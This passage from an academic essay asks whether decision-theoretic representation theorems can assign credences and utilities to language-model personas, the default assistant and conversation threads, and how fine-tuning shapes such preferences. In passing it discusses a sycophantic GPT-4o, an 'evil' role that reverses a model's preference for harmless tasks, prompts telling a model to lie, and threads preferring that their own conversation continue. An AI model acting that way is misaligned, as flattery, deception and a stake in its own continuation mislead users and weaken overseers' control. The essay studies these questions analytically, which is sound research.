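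Further training of the same network could also change his ranking, even if his description stayed the same. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether models could follow the risk preferences of assigned personas more closely. One method they used, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. They report that it improved the models' economic rationality on measures concerning losses.

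A more serious problem is that an even split between Oslo and Lyon could mean either that the doctor is indifferent or that the doctors who fit the prompt have opposite preferences. Any mixture of rankings has this ambiguity.

We could instead accept that his ranking is incomplete. Truman Bewley showed in 1986 that if we drop completeness but keep other standard axioms, we can represent an agent by a set of credence functions. The agent prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Suppose the doctor's credences in rain run from 0.5 to 0.7, and his utility is linear. The rain bet is then worth between 5 and 7 units. He prefers the bet to a sure 4 units and a sure 8 to the bet, but he has no preference between the bet and a sure 6.

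The network has to write an answer even if the doctor can't rank the bet against a sure 6 units, but a small improvement can expose the gap. If he were indifferent, raising the sure sum to 6.2 should make him take it, whereas if he can't rank the two, it may not. In a theory by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which Andrews mentions as an alternative standard for models, an agent instead judges each option by the least favourable credence in the set. The rain bet would then be worth 5 to the doctor, and a bet that pays 10 if it stays dry would be worth 3, so he would prefer a sure 6 to either. His ranking would be complete, and the set would represent his dislike of unknown odds.

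An incomplete ranking suits characters well, because it separates the choices that a description settles from those it leaves open. We would also need a range of utilities, since the description doesn't specify exactly how cautious the doctor is. But it is hard to decide which possible doctors to include. A doctor who is certain of a drought also fits the description, and if we include every doctor who fits, his credences could be anything from 0 to 1. We could use the network's probabilities to exclude unlikely doctors, but then the range would depend on the network again, and on an arbitrary cut-off.

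A third view is that there is no fact about what the doctor prefers, just as there is presumably no fact about Hamlet's blood type. This is most plausible when reordering the options or substituting a synonym changes his answer, because neither he nor his situation has changed. It is less plausible when his answers stay the same, because the network then seems to be giving him something that behaves like a preference, even if his author never thought of it.

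An incomplete preference ranking seems the most accurate account of a character as described. To get a single credence, we have to count the network's contributions as the character's, and then the theorem describes the preferences of the network and the character description together.

### Changing the role and keeping the choice

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) is the most direct test of whether roles affect the coherence of choices, but also the weakest. Wen gave OpenAI's o1-mini a system prompt for a basic assistant, a biotechnology expert or an economist, and collected 100 runs for each role. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two products over 25 rounds with changing prices. A run's efficiency score is 1 minus the fraction by which budgets must be cut to remove contradictions between its choices, so a consistent run scores 1.

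| Role | Violations of the generalised axiom | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Basic assistant | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic assistant, rerun | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen concludes that specialisation makes models less rational, and Andrews cites the study as showing that roles reduce consistency. The violation counts don't support this. The biotechnology expert had fewer violations than the basic assistant had in its first test, and the basic assistant's total fell from 99 to 70 when Wen repeated the test.

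The efficiency scores seem more likely to reflect a calculation error than a biotechnology expert with almost no consistent preferences. If the violations are counts out of 100 runs, as they appear to be, the expert's 12 consistent runs each score 1 and contribute 0.12 of its 0.127 average, so the other 88 must average about 0.008. With fixed budgets that the model spends in full, a score that low would require some price to change more than a hundredfold between rounds. Wen also lists an earlier GPT model from Chen and colleagues with 3 violations and an average of 0.873, but 97 perfect scores would make the average at least 0.97. Andrews gives Chen and colleagues' averages as over 0.997.

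Even reliable scores wouldn't show a change in credence or utility, because they measure only how close the choices come to fitting some utility function. Being a biotechnologist doesn't determine how much of product A someone would buy, so if a role made these choices less consistent, the character may have had no preference between the products.

GPT-4.1 gambled for much longer when it played a poor character than when it played a rich one. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had it play slot machines as a rich, a middle-income or a poor character. A win paid twice the stake. One machine paid out 50% of the time and another 35%, while a third started at 40% and became more likely to pay out after each loss. The model wasn't told the odds. In each round, it could bet or end the session, up to a limit of 50 rounds. Over 150 sessions per character,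 the rich character lasted an average of 1.1 rounds, the middle-income character 7.8 and the poor one 37.4. The rich character usually stopped without betting.

Dubedy interprets this as prospect theory, the theory that people judge outcomes against a reference point and take more risks when they face losses. He says the model reproduced the pattern without instruction. But the prompt included instructions for the rich character to "avoid unnecessary risk" and for the poor one to "take calculated risks". Their starting balances also differed, from $10,000 down to $50, so we can't separate the effect of wealth from that of the instructions. The change is probably in utility, since the characters had no evidence about the machine when the rich one walked away, but the prompt had largely specified the preference that the choices showed.

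The characters' stated beliefs are less informative. The average fairness rating was 60 out of 100 for the 50% machine and 54 for the 35% machine, a small difference given how much the odds differed. The poor character's risk ratings hardly changed from round to round (a correlation of 0.03). He rated the risk at 63, while the rich character rated it at 17.5. If these ratings describe the machine, the poor character kept playing although he thought it more dangerous than the rich character did. But the ratings may describe the action each character chose, and betting is riskier than stopping.

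Stating the odds removes much of this uncertainty. *More Than Just Style* (2026) compares characters of the "thinking" and "feeling" personality types on a set of gambles. In three of four models, the thinking characters more often chose the gamble with less variable payoffs. If both types accept the stated odds, this is a difference in utility. But the choices in Llama 3.1 8B depended heavily on wording. When the experimenters added each gamble's expected payoff to the prompt, which gave no new information to anyone who could do the arithmetic, 82.5% of the thinking characters' choices and 50% of the feeling characters' choices changed. Choosing at random the second time would change about half of the choices, so the feeling characters were no more consistent than chance, and the thinking characters systematically reversed their choices.

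In the same study, the characters also chose between machines with different amounts of past data. In Llama 3.2 3B, thinking characters picked the less-tested machine 84.2% of the time and feeling characters 31.3%. The thinking characters might be more optimistic about unfamiliar machines, or they might care more about learning how those machines work. We can't tell from these choices whether the characters differ in credence or in utility.

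*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) changes the role more cleanly. The study gave each of eight descriptions, ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking, to 50 agents and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The agents completed 120 trials of a foraging game in which they had to learn from experience how often predators attacked. The study then fitted a number for each agent's attitude to risk. However, an agent who takes more risks also sees more attacks and may form different beliefs about them. Unless the fitted model accounts for what each agent has seen, this difference in credence could appear as a difference in taste.

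Other experiments specify a character's preferences in advance and test whether its choices reflect them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 24 characters defined by how much they care about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment, and compares these intended weights with weights inferred from choices. A close match would show that the network can turn a description into suitable choices, but not that the character has preferences beyond those described. The character defined as caring about none of the four is more revealing. If it still makes consistent trade-offs, they must come from the network, since the description gives no reason to make them.

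Researchers can tell a changed preference from an echo of the prompt by describing characters without mentioning risk. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) includes descriptions such as "very creative, reflective, and eager to explore", with no words about risk, alongside others that call the character bold or cautious. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) adds characters described only as punctual. If punctual characters also gambled differently from a neutral one, we couldn't attribute a shift in a risk-seeking character's bets entirely to his taste for risk.

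Asking characters questions with known answers gives some evidence about their credences. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes an experiment in which telling models to answer as experts made little difference to their accuracy, even when a "physics expert" answered physics questions. Telling them to answer as a toddler reduced accuracy in four of six models. A role can apparently take knowledge away from a character, although it can't add knowledge that the network lacks. We don't know whether the toddler has different credences or only says different things. Offering it bets would help us tell, because a toddler who really had lower credences in the right answers should also be less willing to bet on them.

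The best evidence that a role changes utilities comes from inside the network. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic and inserted replies that carried them out. When the model played the assistant, their preference probe, trained on the assistant's choices, scored the harmless versions 4.52 points higher. When the model played an evil character, the probe scored the harmful versions 1.15 points higher. To check whether the wording alone could explain the reversal, they trained a second probe on a separate model that encodes the content of text. That probe scored the harmless versions higher in both roles, though the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01 under the evil one. So the evil role seems to change how the network evaluates the tasks, and not just the words it processes.

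The corresponding evidence for credences is weaker. When the prompt told the model to lie, the preference probe reversed its scores for true and false statements, but so did the text-based probe. The wording alone may therefore explain the reversal.

Gilg and colleagues also altered the network's activations to make a character choose tasks that went against his prompt. A researcher might therefore be able to carry out Elliott's procedure without rewriting the doctor's description. She could change what he wants by altering activations, then check whether a single credence in rain still explains his bets. But the pattern she would be altering also differs between true and false statements, so she might change what he believes at the same time.

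## Would the theorem describe the assistant persona?

The assistant persona answers whenever the prompt assigns no other role, so it makes choices in far more conversations than the doctor or the gambler, and developers have trained it to show similar traits in all of them. In the rain case, it prefers the bet to a sure 6 units but prefers a sure 8 units to the bet. If it values money linearly and both choices come from one agent, its credence in rain is between 0.6 and 0.8, and a few more questions would narrow the range.

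Training also partly answers the objection that a short description leaves most of a character's preferences open. A developer who rewards thousands of careful and honest replies settles many choices that a two-sentence prompt doesn't. Some of the resulting preferences seem fairly durable. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, is mostly sceptical about attributing beliefs and desires to models, but he accepts that a few preferences seem to persist across a whole model, such as the support for animal welfare in Anthropic's Claude models.

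However, "the assistant" is ambiguous in the way "the tiger" is. It could refer to a single agent that takes part in millions of conversations, or to a kind of agent, with a new instance in each conversation.

### Agents tied to conversations

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there is roughly one agent per conversation. He first sets aside whether models really have beliefs and defines "quasi-beliefs" instead. A system has a quasi-belief that it will rain if we can interpret its behaviour, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes it will rain. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretationists such as Dennett use this condition as a theory of what beliefs are, but Chalmers uses it only to define the term "quasi-belief".

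Quasi-beliefs are therefore easy to have, as he admits. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat and a quasi-desire to cover the floor. Congdon complains that the definition doesn't distinguish a modern model from a 1960s chatbot. This matters for whether the assistant has a mind, but much less for a representation theorem, which only requires a pattern of choices. A credence derived from such a pattern is close to what Keeling and Street call a credence in the behaviourist sense.

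Chalmers then considers what has the quasi-beliefs, and Congdon describes four candidates. The first is the model itself, but its weights are only numbers and do nothing until a computer runs them. The second is a particular piece of hardware, but it usually serves many users at once, and a conversation can move from it to another machine. The third is a virtual instance, meaning one running copy of a model that several machines keep going in turn. Chalmers rejects this too, because a service can switch models in the middle of a conversation without the user's interlocutor seeming to disappear.

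The remaining candidate is the thread, a series of model instances in which each new instance receives the previous one's conversation so far as its context. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which shoppers can rely on to stay the same from page to page even though no single machine need hold it. The post adds that Birch had anticipated and rejected this argument, associating it with the philosopher Derek Parfit's views on personal identity.

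Chalmers's definition of a thread links the steps of a conversation by memory, but a representation theorem needs those steps to share a preference ranking. Congdon notes that a user can tell the assistant to act as a villain, which inverts its quasi-beliefs at once. The conversation still passes from each step to the next, so the thread continues by Chalmers's definition. Congdon also considers a service that sends one message to a fast version of GPT-5 and the next to a slower one. He counts these as two threads, but they form one under the definition he quotes, provided that the second version receives the whole conversation. A single thread can therefore contain opposite preferences and pass between networks.

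Congdon concludes that "quasi-belief" is not a very useful concept if one prompt can overturn a quasi-belief. This seems too strong, since a good argument can also overturn a person's belief without showing that they never had it. Chalmers thinks a consistent core of behaviour is enough for interpretation, even if some areas are too inconsistent to interpret. But the villain does show that we can't pool choices just because they occur in the same thread, so at best the theorem would describe the thread at a particular point.

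Simon Goldstein also ties agents to conversations, but he thinks their beliefs and desires are real. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, he describes a view that he and Harvey Lederman call objective interpretationism. On this view, beliefs and desires exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of behaviour, whether or not the system has structured internal representations that correspond to them. Similarly, tectonic plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology, which includes them only if they help explain the data. Goldstein suspects that much talk of personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs and desires for a whole model. He would assign them to individual agents, "roughly individuated by the conversation".

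Goldstein holds that a thread's desires are genuine, and Chalmers leaves the question open. This difference doesn't affect which choices we may combine, because both would object to treating a million conversations as one agent's behaviour without further argument.

### What an interpretationist needs to find

Interpretationism requires that a system's beliefs and desires explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), take this to mean that the system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views of the world that would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. On this account, we have to attribute beliefs and desires together, so we can't establish the assistant's credences first and look for its preferences later. Nor is an internal representation of rain enough for a belief about rain if the assistant's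 behaviour is too disorganised to count as pursuing anything.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a similar requirement for dispositionalists, who identify beliefs and desires with tendencies to behave in certain ways. They must check whether a system's total set of behavioural dispositions is that of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. But we are still trying to decide whether the total set for the assistant includes its behaviour in one conversation or in all of them.

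Goldstein and Levinstein consider two reasons to doubt that models meet the interpretationist's standard. The first is that a model only produces text. They reply that a person who only ever sent text could still have beliefs and desires, and that some models now control robots or software tools. The second reason is instability, which they think may be the most serious threat. If a small change in a question's wording greatly changes the answer, the model is hard to interpret as using different means to reach one goal.

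They offer two replies to this second objection and don't choose between them. The first is that each session with the model produces a different agent. An assistant playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while the one that wrote a poem yesterday had the opposite priorities. Each agent's own beliefs and desires explain its behavior well, so instability across sessions is no more puzzling than disagreement between people.

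Their other reply is that the instability is only apparent, because a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different behaviour. Suppose a cautious user and a bold user each ask the assistant to choose for them between the rain bet and a sure 6 units. It takes the 6 units for the cautious user and the bet for the bold one. Its preference reverses if we describe the options by their payouts, but stays the same if we describe them as "the choice this user will like" and "the choice this user won't like".

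This second reply would let us pool choices from every conversation, but we would no longer be measuring a credence in rain. Suppose the assistant can't tell which kind of user it is talking to, and is indifferent between the two answers. If it cares only about pleasing the user, and cares equally about pleasing either kind, then it has a credence of 0.5 that the user is bold, whatever its credence in rain. The reply also risks becoming unfalsifiable, since any record of choices fits the goal of pleasing users if we infer what pleased them from the assistant's answers. A researcher would need separate evidence of what pleases users, such as their own ratings, and would have to show that it predicts the assistant's choices better than a set of ordinary preferences does.

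Assistants that act with tools give interpretationists more to explain. Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents break a task into parts, run tests and revise plans that fail, which we naturally describe in terms of beliefs and desires. They also advise caution, because the user's prompt supplies the goal, nothing carries over between sessions, and the agent's behaviour may come from a mix of pretraining, fine-tuning and instructions with no clear priority among them.

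An assistant that picks the cheaper of two flights because the user asked it to save money reveals the user's preference, or at most its own preference for following instructions. A researcher who wants to learn the assistant's preferences has to study choices that the instructions leave open. Gilg and colleagues did this by letting the default assistant pick which of two tasks to perform.

### Pooling choices from different agents

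Suppose a researcher wants the assistant's ranking of 20 outcomes, which form 190 pairs. If she asks about each pair in a new conversation, then on Chalmers's view 190 quasi-agents have each made one choice, and none has revealed a ranking. If she asks about all the pairs in one conversation, there is only one thread, but the assistant may repeat its earlier answers or adjust new ones to agree with them. Asking the questions together can therefore produce the coherence she is trying to measure.

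She can avoid this by branching. She saves the conversation before the first question, runs 190 copies of it, and asks each copy one question. Every copy has the same network and history, so every copy starts with the same dispositions. Similarly, a chemist whose tests destroy the samples can take 190 samples from one batch, test each once, and use the results to describe the batch.

Even if each conversation counts as a separate agent, researchers can pool choices from different conversations into one ranking if the agents have the same preferences. They can't pool choices from a single agent if its preferences changed between those choices. Pooling therefore depends on whether the preferences are the same, which researchers can investigate without deciding how many agents there are. The common practice of asking each question in a new conversation measures the assistant at the start of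 a conversation, when the history is empty or contains only the operator's instructions. The result may not hold later in the conversation.

Branches that start with identical dispositions might still become different characters. With the prompt that fitted two kinds of doctor, the first sampled answer determined which doctor appeared in the rest of the thread. The assistant should have this problem to a smaller degree if post-training has narrowed the range of characters that fit an empty prompt. One check is to ask several more questions in each branch. If the branches contain different characters, an early answer should help predict later ones, even on unrelated topics. The check isn't conclusive, because an assistant that merely tries to sound consistent would produce some of the same pattern.

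The number of agents does matter when outcomes concern the assistant itself. Suppose two threads, A and B, each prefer that their own conversation continue. They have the same preference if the researcher writes the outcome as "this conversation continues", but opposite preferences if she writes "conversation A continues and conversation B ends", and then she can't pool their answers. An assistant that regarded both conversations as its own might not care which of them ended. *The Artificial Self*, a post about identity in AI systems, claims that self-models cause behaviour and that human concepts of self and agent often fit AI systems badly. If so, the assistant's answer may depend on what its instructions or training have led it to treat as itself, and a researcher who changes the assistant's description of itself may change the preference she is trying to measure.

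Some chat services now save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, which makes the boundary between conversations less sharp. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a more thorough use of memory in the language agents of Park and colleagues, which are programs that combine a language model with a written record of experiences and plans. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. According to *AI Wellbeing*, the best candidates for such an agent's beliefs are sentences in its memory.

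An agent of this kind could keep its beliefs and goals through many separate runs of the network. The case of a chat assistant with two saved lines about a user's diet is less clear. By Chalmers's definition, a later conversation succeeds an earlier one only if it receives the earlier conversation as context, and a short note contains much less than that. For the theorem, comparing the assistant's choices with and without the notes is enough. If a note about the user's diet changes which foods the assistant recommends but not its other trade-offs, most of its choices with and without the note can still be pooled.

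### Early evidence of consistency

In the best-known early test of an assistant's choices, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods in problems about risk, time, social preferences and food. Andrews reports that its average efficiency score, where 1 is perfect consistency, exceeded 0.997 in all four areas, and that GPT-3.5 scored higher than human subjects in comparable experiments. He adds that the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

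Simple rules can also produce such a high score. A program that always spends half of its budget on each of two goods scores exactly 1, because it makes the same choices as an agent who maximises the product of the two quantities. A program that spends everything on the cheaper good also scores 1. Either rule would get the same score for food, risk or gifts to strangers, without the program having any preferences specific to those things.

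The score can also miss contradictions. Suppose apples and pears both cost 1 and an agent with 10 units buys 4 apples and 6 pears, when 8 apples and 2 pears would have cost the same. Later, apples cost 2 and pears still cost 1, and the agent spends 18 units on 8 apples and 2 pears, although its earlier basket would have cost only 14. These choices violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference. But if we shrink the budgets even slightly, the second basket no longer counts as affordable in the first situation and the contradiction disappears, so the efficiency score is 1. Andrews proves that this almost never happens if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent spends its whole budget, but it can easily happen with round numbers.

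Even without these problems, Chen and colleagues' result would support only consistency within each area. With a separate utility function for each area, we know how the model trades apples for pears, and money today for money next month, but not how it trades pears for money next month. A single ranking for the assistant would have to include such comparisons.

### Fitting one scale to many outcomes

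Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for such a ranking by fitting utilities to models' choices between pairs of outcomes. According to Andrews, they found that larger models largely satisfy the expected utility axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals. If the result holds up, it is the most direct support for a single ordering, because it concerns how a model ranks many outcomes.

To see how much such a fit can establish, take a common formula for choices that vary from one run to the next:

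probability of choosing a over b = 1 / (1 + e^−(utility of a − utility of b))

Suppose the assistant chooses a over b in 73% of conversations and b over c in 73%. Each pair then differs in utility by about 1, so a and c differ by about 2, and the formula predicts that the assistant will choose a over c 88% of the time. If it does, the scale has predicted a comparison that the researcher didn't use to build it. With hundreds of outcomes and thousands of pairs, accurate predictions like this would be good evidence that the choices have a common structure.

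Fitting the formula wouldn't be evidence of a single agent, however, because a mixture of characters with different rankings can fit it too. Suppose that 58% of the characters behind the default assistant rank three outcomes abc (a first, c last), 15% acb, 15% bac and 12% cba. They would choose a over b 73% of the time, b over c 73% and a over c 88%, as the formula predicts. The scale would describe the population accurately, but 42% of the characters would disagree with the ranking abc on at least one pair.

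Forced choices can also hide the fact that an assistant has no view. If a researcher accepts only "A" or "B" as an answer, such an assistant may always pick the first option. Averaging over both orders of presentation then gives the options equal fitted utilities, just as if the assistant had compared them carefully and found them equally good.

The assistant may have a single underlying ranking even if its choices depend on the order of the options. Suppose the rain bet is worth 7 units to it, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus worth 2 units. The assistant then switches to the sure sum at 9 units when the bet comes first, and at 5 when the sure sum comes first. If it values money linearly, the two orders suggest credences of 0.9 and 0.5, and their average of 0.7 is correct. Its choices between options that differ by more than 2 units are the same in either order. But if the two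 orders bring out two different characters, with credences of 0.9 and 0.5, the average belongs to neither of them. To tell these cases apart, the researcher could measure the bonus on many unrelated choices. A constant bonus of 2 units would suggest a bias in one chooser.

Existing results suggest that the assistant's ranking is clearest where the options differ most. Nguyen asked six models which of two tasks they would rather perform, and they favoured the harmless task over the harmful one. By contrast, Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order of two moral violations usually changed a model's ranking or the pattern of its violations of the axioms. Their models answered without reasoning first, so the result may overstate how unstable the models are in normal use. Together, the two results fit an assistant whose coarse ordering holds across conversations, with harmful tasks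 ranked low, but whose finer comparisons depend heavily on how the options are presented. A theorem that yields exact credences requires the finer comparisons too.

Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens. One possible explanation is that a model with room to calculate can work out the average payoff of each lottery and choose the one with the highest. It would then satisfy the axioms in every conversation, with a utility linear in money. This would be a real and stable disposition, and it would justify pooling the assistant's choices between monetary lotteries. But it gives no reason to expect the same stability for outcomes without a price, such as which of two tasks to perform. And where the prompt states the odds, the choices don't reveal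 the assistant's own credences.

### Exploiting the assistant

Decision theorists often argue that incoherence harms an agent because others can exploit it. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) observe that this applies to language models, because their incoherent probabilities expose them to sure losses on bets and their intransitive preferences expose them to money pumps.

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the victim prefers to make. Suppose the assistant owns c, prefers b to c, a to b, and c to a, and will pay 1 unit for any trade it prefers. A merchant sells it b for c and 1 unit, then a for b and 1 unit, then c for a and 1 unit. The assistant has c again and is 3 units poorer.

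If the merchant opens a new conversation for every trade, and each conversation is its own agent, then three agents each make one trade that they prefer, and none of them shows a cycle of preferences. But the company whose account pays for the trades loses 3 units. So a money pump across conversations gives an operator a good reason to want consistency, whether or not there is a single incoherent agent. The same is true of bets against probabilities that the assistant states in different conversations.

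A pump run within one conversation is much stronger evidence about the agent in that conversation than a pump spread across several. By the third trade, the assistant can see in its context that it has already paid 2 units and is about to buy back what it started with. If it still agrees, we can't blame the loss on a lack of memory between threads. If it refuses, it may have had no transitive ranking at the outset, but noticed the trick and decided to stop trading. A report that a model is exploitable omits the most important detail for identifying the chooser if it doesn't say whether the trades shared a context.

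Paleka and colleagues (2025) tested models' forecasts on logically related questions, such as an event and its negation. Andrews reports that they found substantial violations even in models with extended reasoning, and that models' consistency predicted how accurate their forecasts were. The forecasts are stated probabilities, so they aren't direct evidence of credences derived from choices. But the violations make it less likely that the assistant has, for every event, a single precise credence that a well-designed bet would reveal.

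### Preferences that change during a conversation

The assistant's choices can also depend on what it has already done. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a study by Mei and colleagues (2024) that included the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had first played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but it tended to ask for less as a responder if it had first played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can use game theory to deal with other agents.

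A decision theorist also has reason not to pool the assistant's early and late choices. Suppose the players are splitting 10 units, and the assistant is sure that the other player would accept 5. If it offers 3, it keeps 7 if the other player accepts and nothing otherwise. An assistant that cares only about its own share and values units linearly should offer 3 rather than 5 if its credence that 3 will be accepted is above 5/7. After a round as the responder, it might offer 5 because its credence has fallen below 5/7, or because it now cares more about fairness. In the first case, we could keep one utility function and let the credence change with the evidence, as we would for a person. In the second, we would need different utility functions for the early and late choices, even though the same assistant made them in the same thread.

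Long conversations may take a model further from its default persona. Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who say that a new entity gradually emerged from their conversations with a model. They often give it a name (his invented example is "Aura"), describe its beliefs and projects, and become convinced that it is conscious. Congdon says that such reports became common after a particularly sycophantic version of GPT-4o was released in early 2025, and regards these awakenings as at best an illusion. The emails are weak evidence of preferences, since users choose what to report and may have prompted much of it. But if a persona like Aura does choose differently from the default assistant, a ranking measured in fresh conversations won't describe its preferences.

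A researcher could measure this drift by copying a long conversation as it stood after the first message, the tenth and the two-hundredth, giving each copy the same choices, and fitting credences and utilities separately at each point. She should repeat the test with different users' conversations and compare ordinary ones about code or travel with emotional or philosophical ones. If the utilities stay close together, she can combine choices from long and short conversations into one ranking. If they separate only in certain kinds of conversation, the default assistant may still have a fairly stable ranking, and she should treat the character that develops in those conversations as a different chooser, even if the service still displays the assistant's name.

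## Does fine-tuning give a model stable preferences that its base version lacks?

A base model has no default assistant. It continues whatever text it receives, and if the text doesn't say who is speaking, the choices in the continuation could be anyone's. So if the assistant has stable preferences, post-training either created them or selected them from the preferences of characters the base model could already write.

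Training could add several kinds of stability. It could make choices coherent, so that the doctor never prefers the rain bet to 6 units, 6 units to 5.5, and 5.5 units to the bet. It could keep choices the same when the question is reworded, so that he still takes the 6 units when the researcher lists the bet first or calls it a wager. It could also keep choices the same across characters, so that the gambler switches between the bet and a sure sum at the same point as the doctor. A model can have the first kind without the others. If each character is coherent but their preferences differ, a representation theorem describes each character separately and does not describe the network.

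### What a reward changes

Developers fine-tune models in two main ways. One is to train the network on instructions paired with suitable replies. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing the reasoning of base models, points out that the network is still learning to predict the next token in this case. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the network writes its own replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the network as it was before this stage, so that the network doesn't end up producing odd replies just because they score highly.

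For a single prompt, this kind of training tries to maximise

average reward − beta × average of log(new probability / reference probability)

where both averages are over the replies of the new model, and beta sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are only two possible replies, A and B. At the maximum, moving a little probability from B to A can't improve the total, so "reward − beta × log(new probability / reference probability)" must have the same value for both replies. Rearranging gives

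new odds of A over B = reference odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B) / beta)

With any number of replies, the new probability of each is proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward / beta).

Suppose A earns 1 more unit of reward than B under both the doctor's and the gambler's prompts, and beta is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of A by e, or about 2.7. If the doctor's reference probability of A is 0.9, his trained probability is about 0.96. If the gambler's is 0.1, his trained probability is about 0.23, so he still usually chooses B. Raising his probability of A from 0.1 to 0.5 would add 0.4 to the average reward but incur a penalty of 0.51, leaving him with a lower score than without training. With a beta of 0.2, the penalty is one-fifth as strong and his trained probability of A is about 0.94. He chooses A more often than B once beta falls below about 0.46.

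Even a small beta doesn't remove the role's influence, because training multiplies the odds of choosing A by the same number in both roles. Whatever beta is, the doctor's odds remain 81 times the gambler's after training.

This affects the credences we infer. Suppose the reward for each choice is its average payout when rain has a probability of 0.7. The rain bet then scores 7, and a sure sum scores its own amount. Before training, one role favours the bet by 9 to 1 whatever the sure sum is, and another favours the sure sum by 9 to 1. After training with a beta of 1, the first role is equally likely to choose either option when the sure sum is 9.2 units, and the second when it is 4.8, so the betting formula gives credences of 0.92 and 0.48. With a beta of 0.2, the credences are 0.74 and 0.66. The reward pulls both roles' inferred credences towards 0.7, but neither reaches it.

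Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat the network's raw scores for the answers "A" and "B" as direct measurements of its utilities, because the rule that turns scores into probabilities is the same as a standard economic model of choice with random errors. In a network trained as above, however, the difference between the two scores is the difference in reward divided by beta, plus the logarithm of the reference odds. Part of the measured "utility" therefore comes from the reference model. We could call this part a preference too, but then we would have to say that the reference model already had preferences.

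The reward doesn't fix any comparison between prompts either. Adding 100 to the reward of every reply to one prompt multiplies each reply's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. So a developer who rewards good choices between apples and pears in one prompt, and between money today and money next month in another, hasn't trained the network to rank pears against money. She would have to train it on a prompt that offers that choice.

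If a developer gives every option a fixed score and trains on every pair, the rewards are transitive, but the trained choices may still keep some of the base model's incoherence. Suppose a base model chooses a over b, b over c and c over a 73% of the time each. Rewards of 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c, with a beta of 1, change these rates to 88%, 88% and 27%. The majority choices no longer form a cycle, but the three rates sum to 2.03, just above the maximum of 2 that a mixture of rankings allows.

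All of this assumes that training finds the best possible probabilities for every prompt. Real training uses a limited number of prompts, stops early, and may never sample the reply it is supposed to encourage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, compares the rewards of several replies sampled for the same prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that GRPO's training signal is weaker when most of these replies choose the same option. If the gambler chooses A a tenth of the time and each group has eight replies, 43% of the groups contain no A.

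The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Rewarding the assistant for choosing A could make the gambler choose A more often, even if he never appeared in training, so real models could be more consistent across roles than the formula predicts. But a developer who rewards faithful role-play will reward the doctor for caution and the gambler for boldness, and training will then make their choices differ more.

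Yamin and colleagues' tests allow for several kinds of near-rational agent, including one that weighs expected utility against departing from a default policy. A network trained with the penalty can therefore pass as near-rational within one role. But when the role changes, the default policy changes too, and the choices made across roles may not fit any single agent of this kind.

### Testing a base model

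To find out what fine-tuning adds, we could give a base model and its post-trained version the same choices, but the base model may not answer in a usable form. When Liu and colleagues experimented with base models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, they always trained the models on examples first, because this taught them to answer a multiple-choice question with an option number.

Erratic answers from a base model without this training wouldn't show that it lacks preferences, because it may not have learned that the number after "Answer:" is supposed to express a view. In that case, the test measures only its grasp of the format. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) runs into the same problem when it uses models as judges. Its base models can't judge against written criteria at all, so the gap between a base model and its post-trained version reflects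 both learning to judge and any knowledge of the field that post-training added.

Control questions can help show whether a model is doing the task. In that study, each batch includes thirty real texts and thirty made of shuffled words, and a judge that can't tell them apart isn't doing the task. A researcher studying choices could include pairs in which one option is better in every respect. If a base model doesn't choose $30 over $20 in either order, we can learn little about its preferences from its other answers. If it passes this check but its choices between risky and safe options change with the wording, we have better evidence that it lacks a stable preference about risk. The researcher could also show the model a few completed examples first, or present the choice as a scene in a story, which is closer to the text it was trained on.

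The coin-flip tests by Marks and colleagues and by Nguyen largely avoid the problem, since the model only has to predict the next word of a message. The bias they found in many post-trained models, but hardly at all in most base models, is probably the clearest sign of a preference that a base model lacks. But it concerns a broad contrast between harmful and harmless tasks, and we would need finer comparisons to derive a credence.

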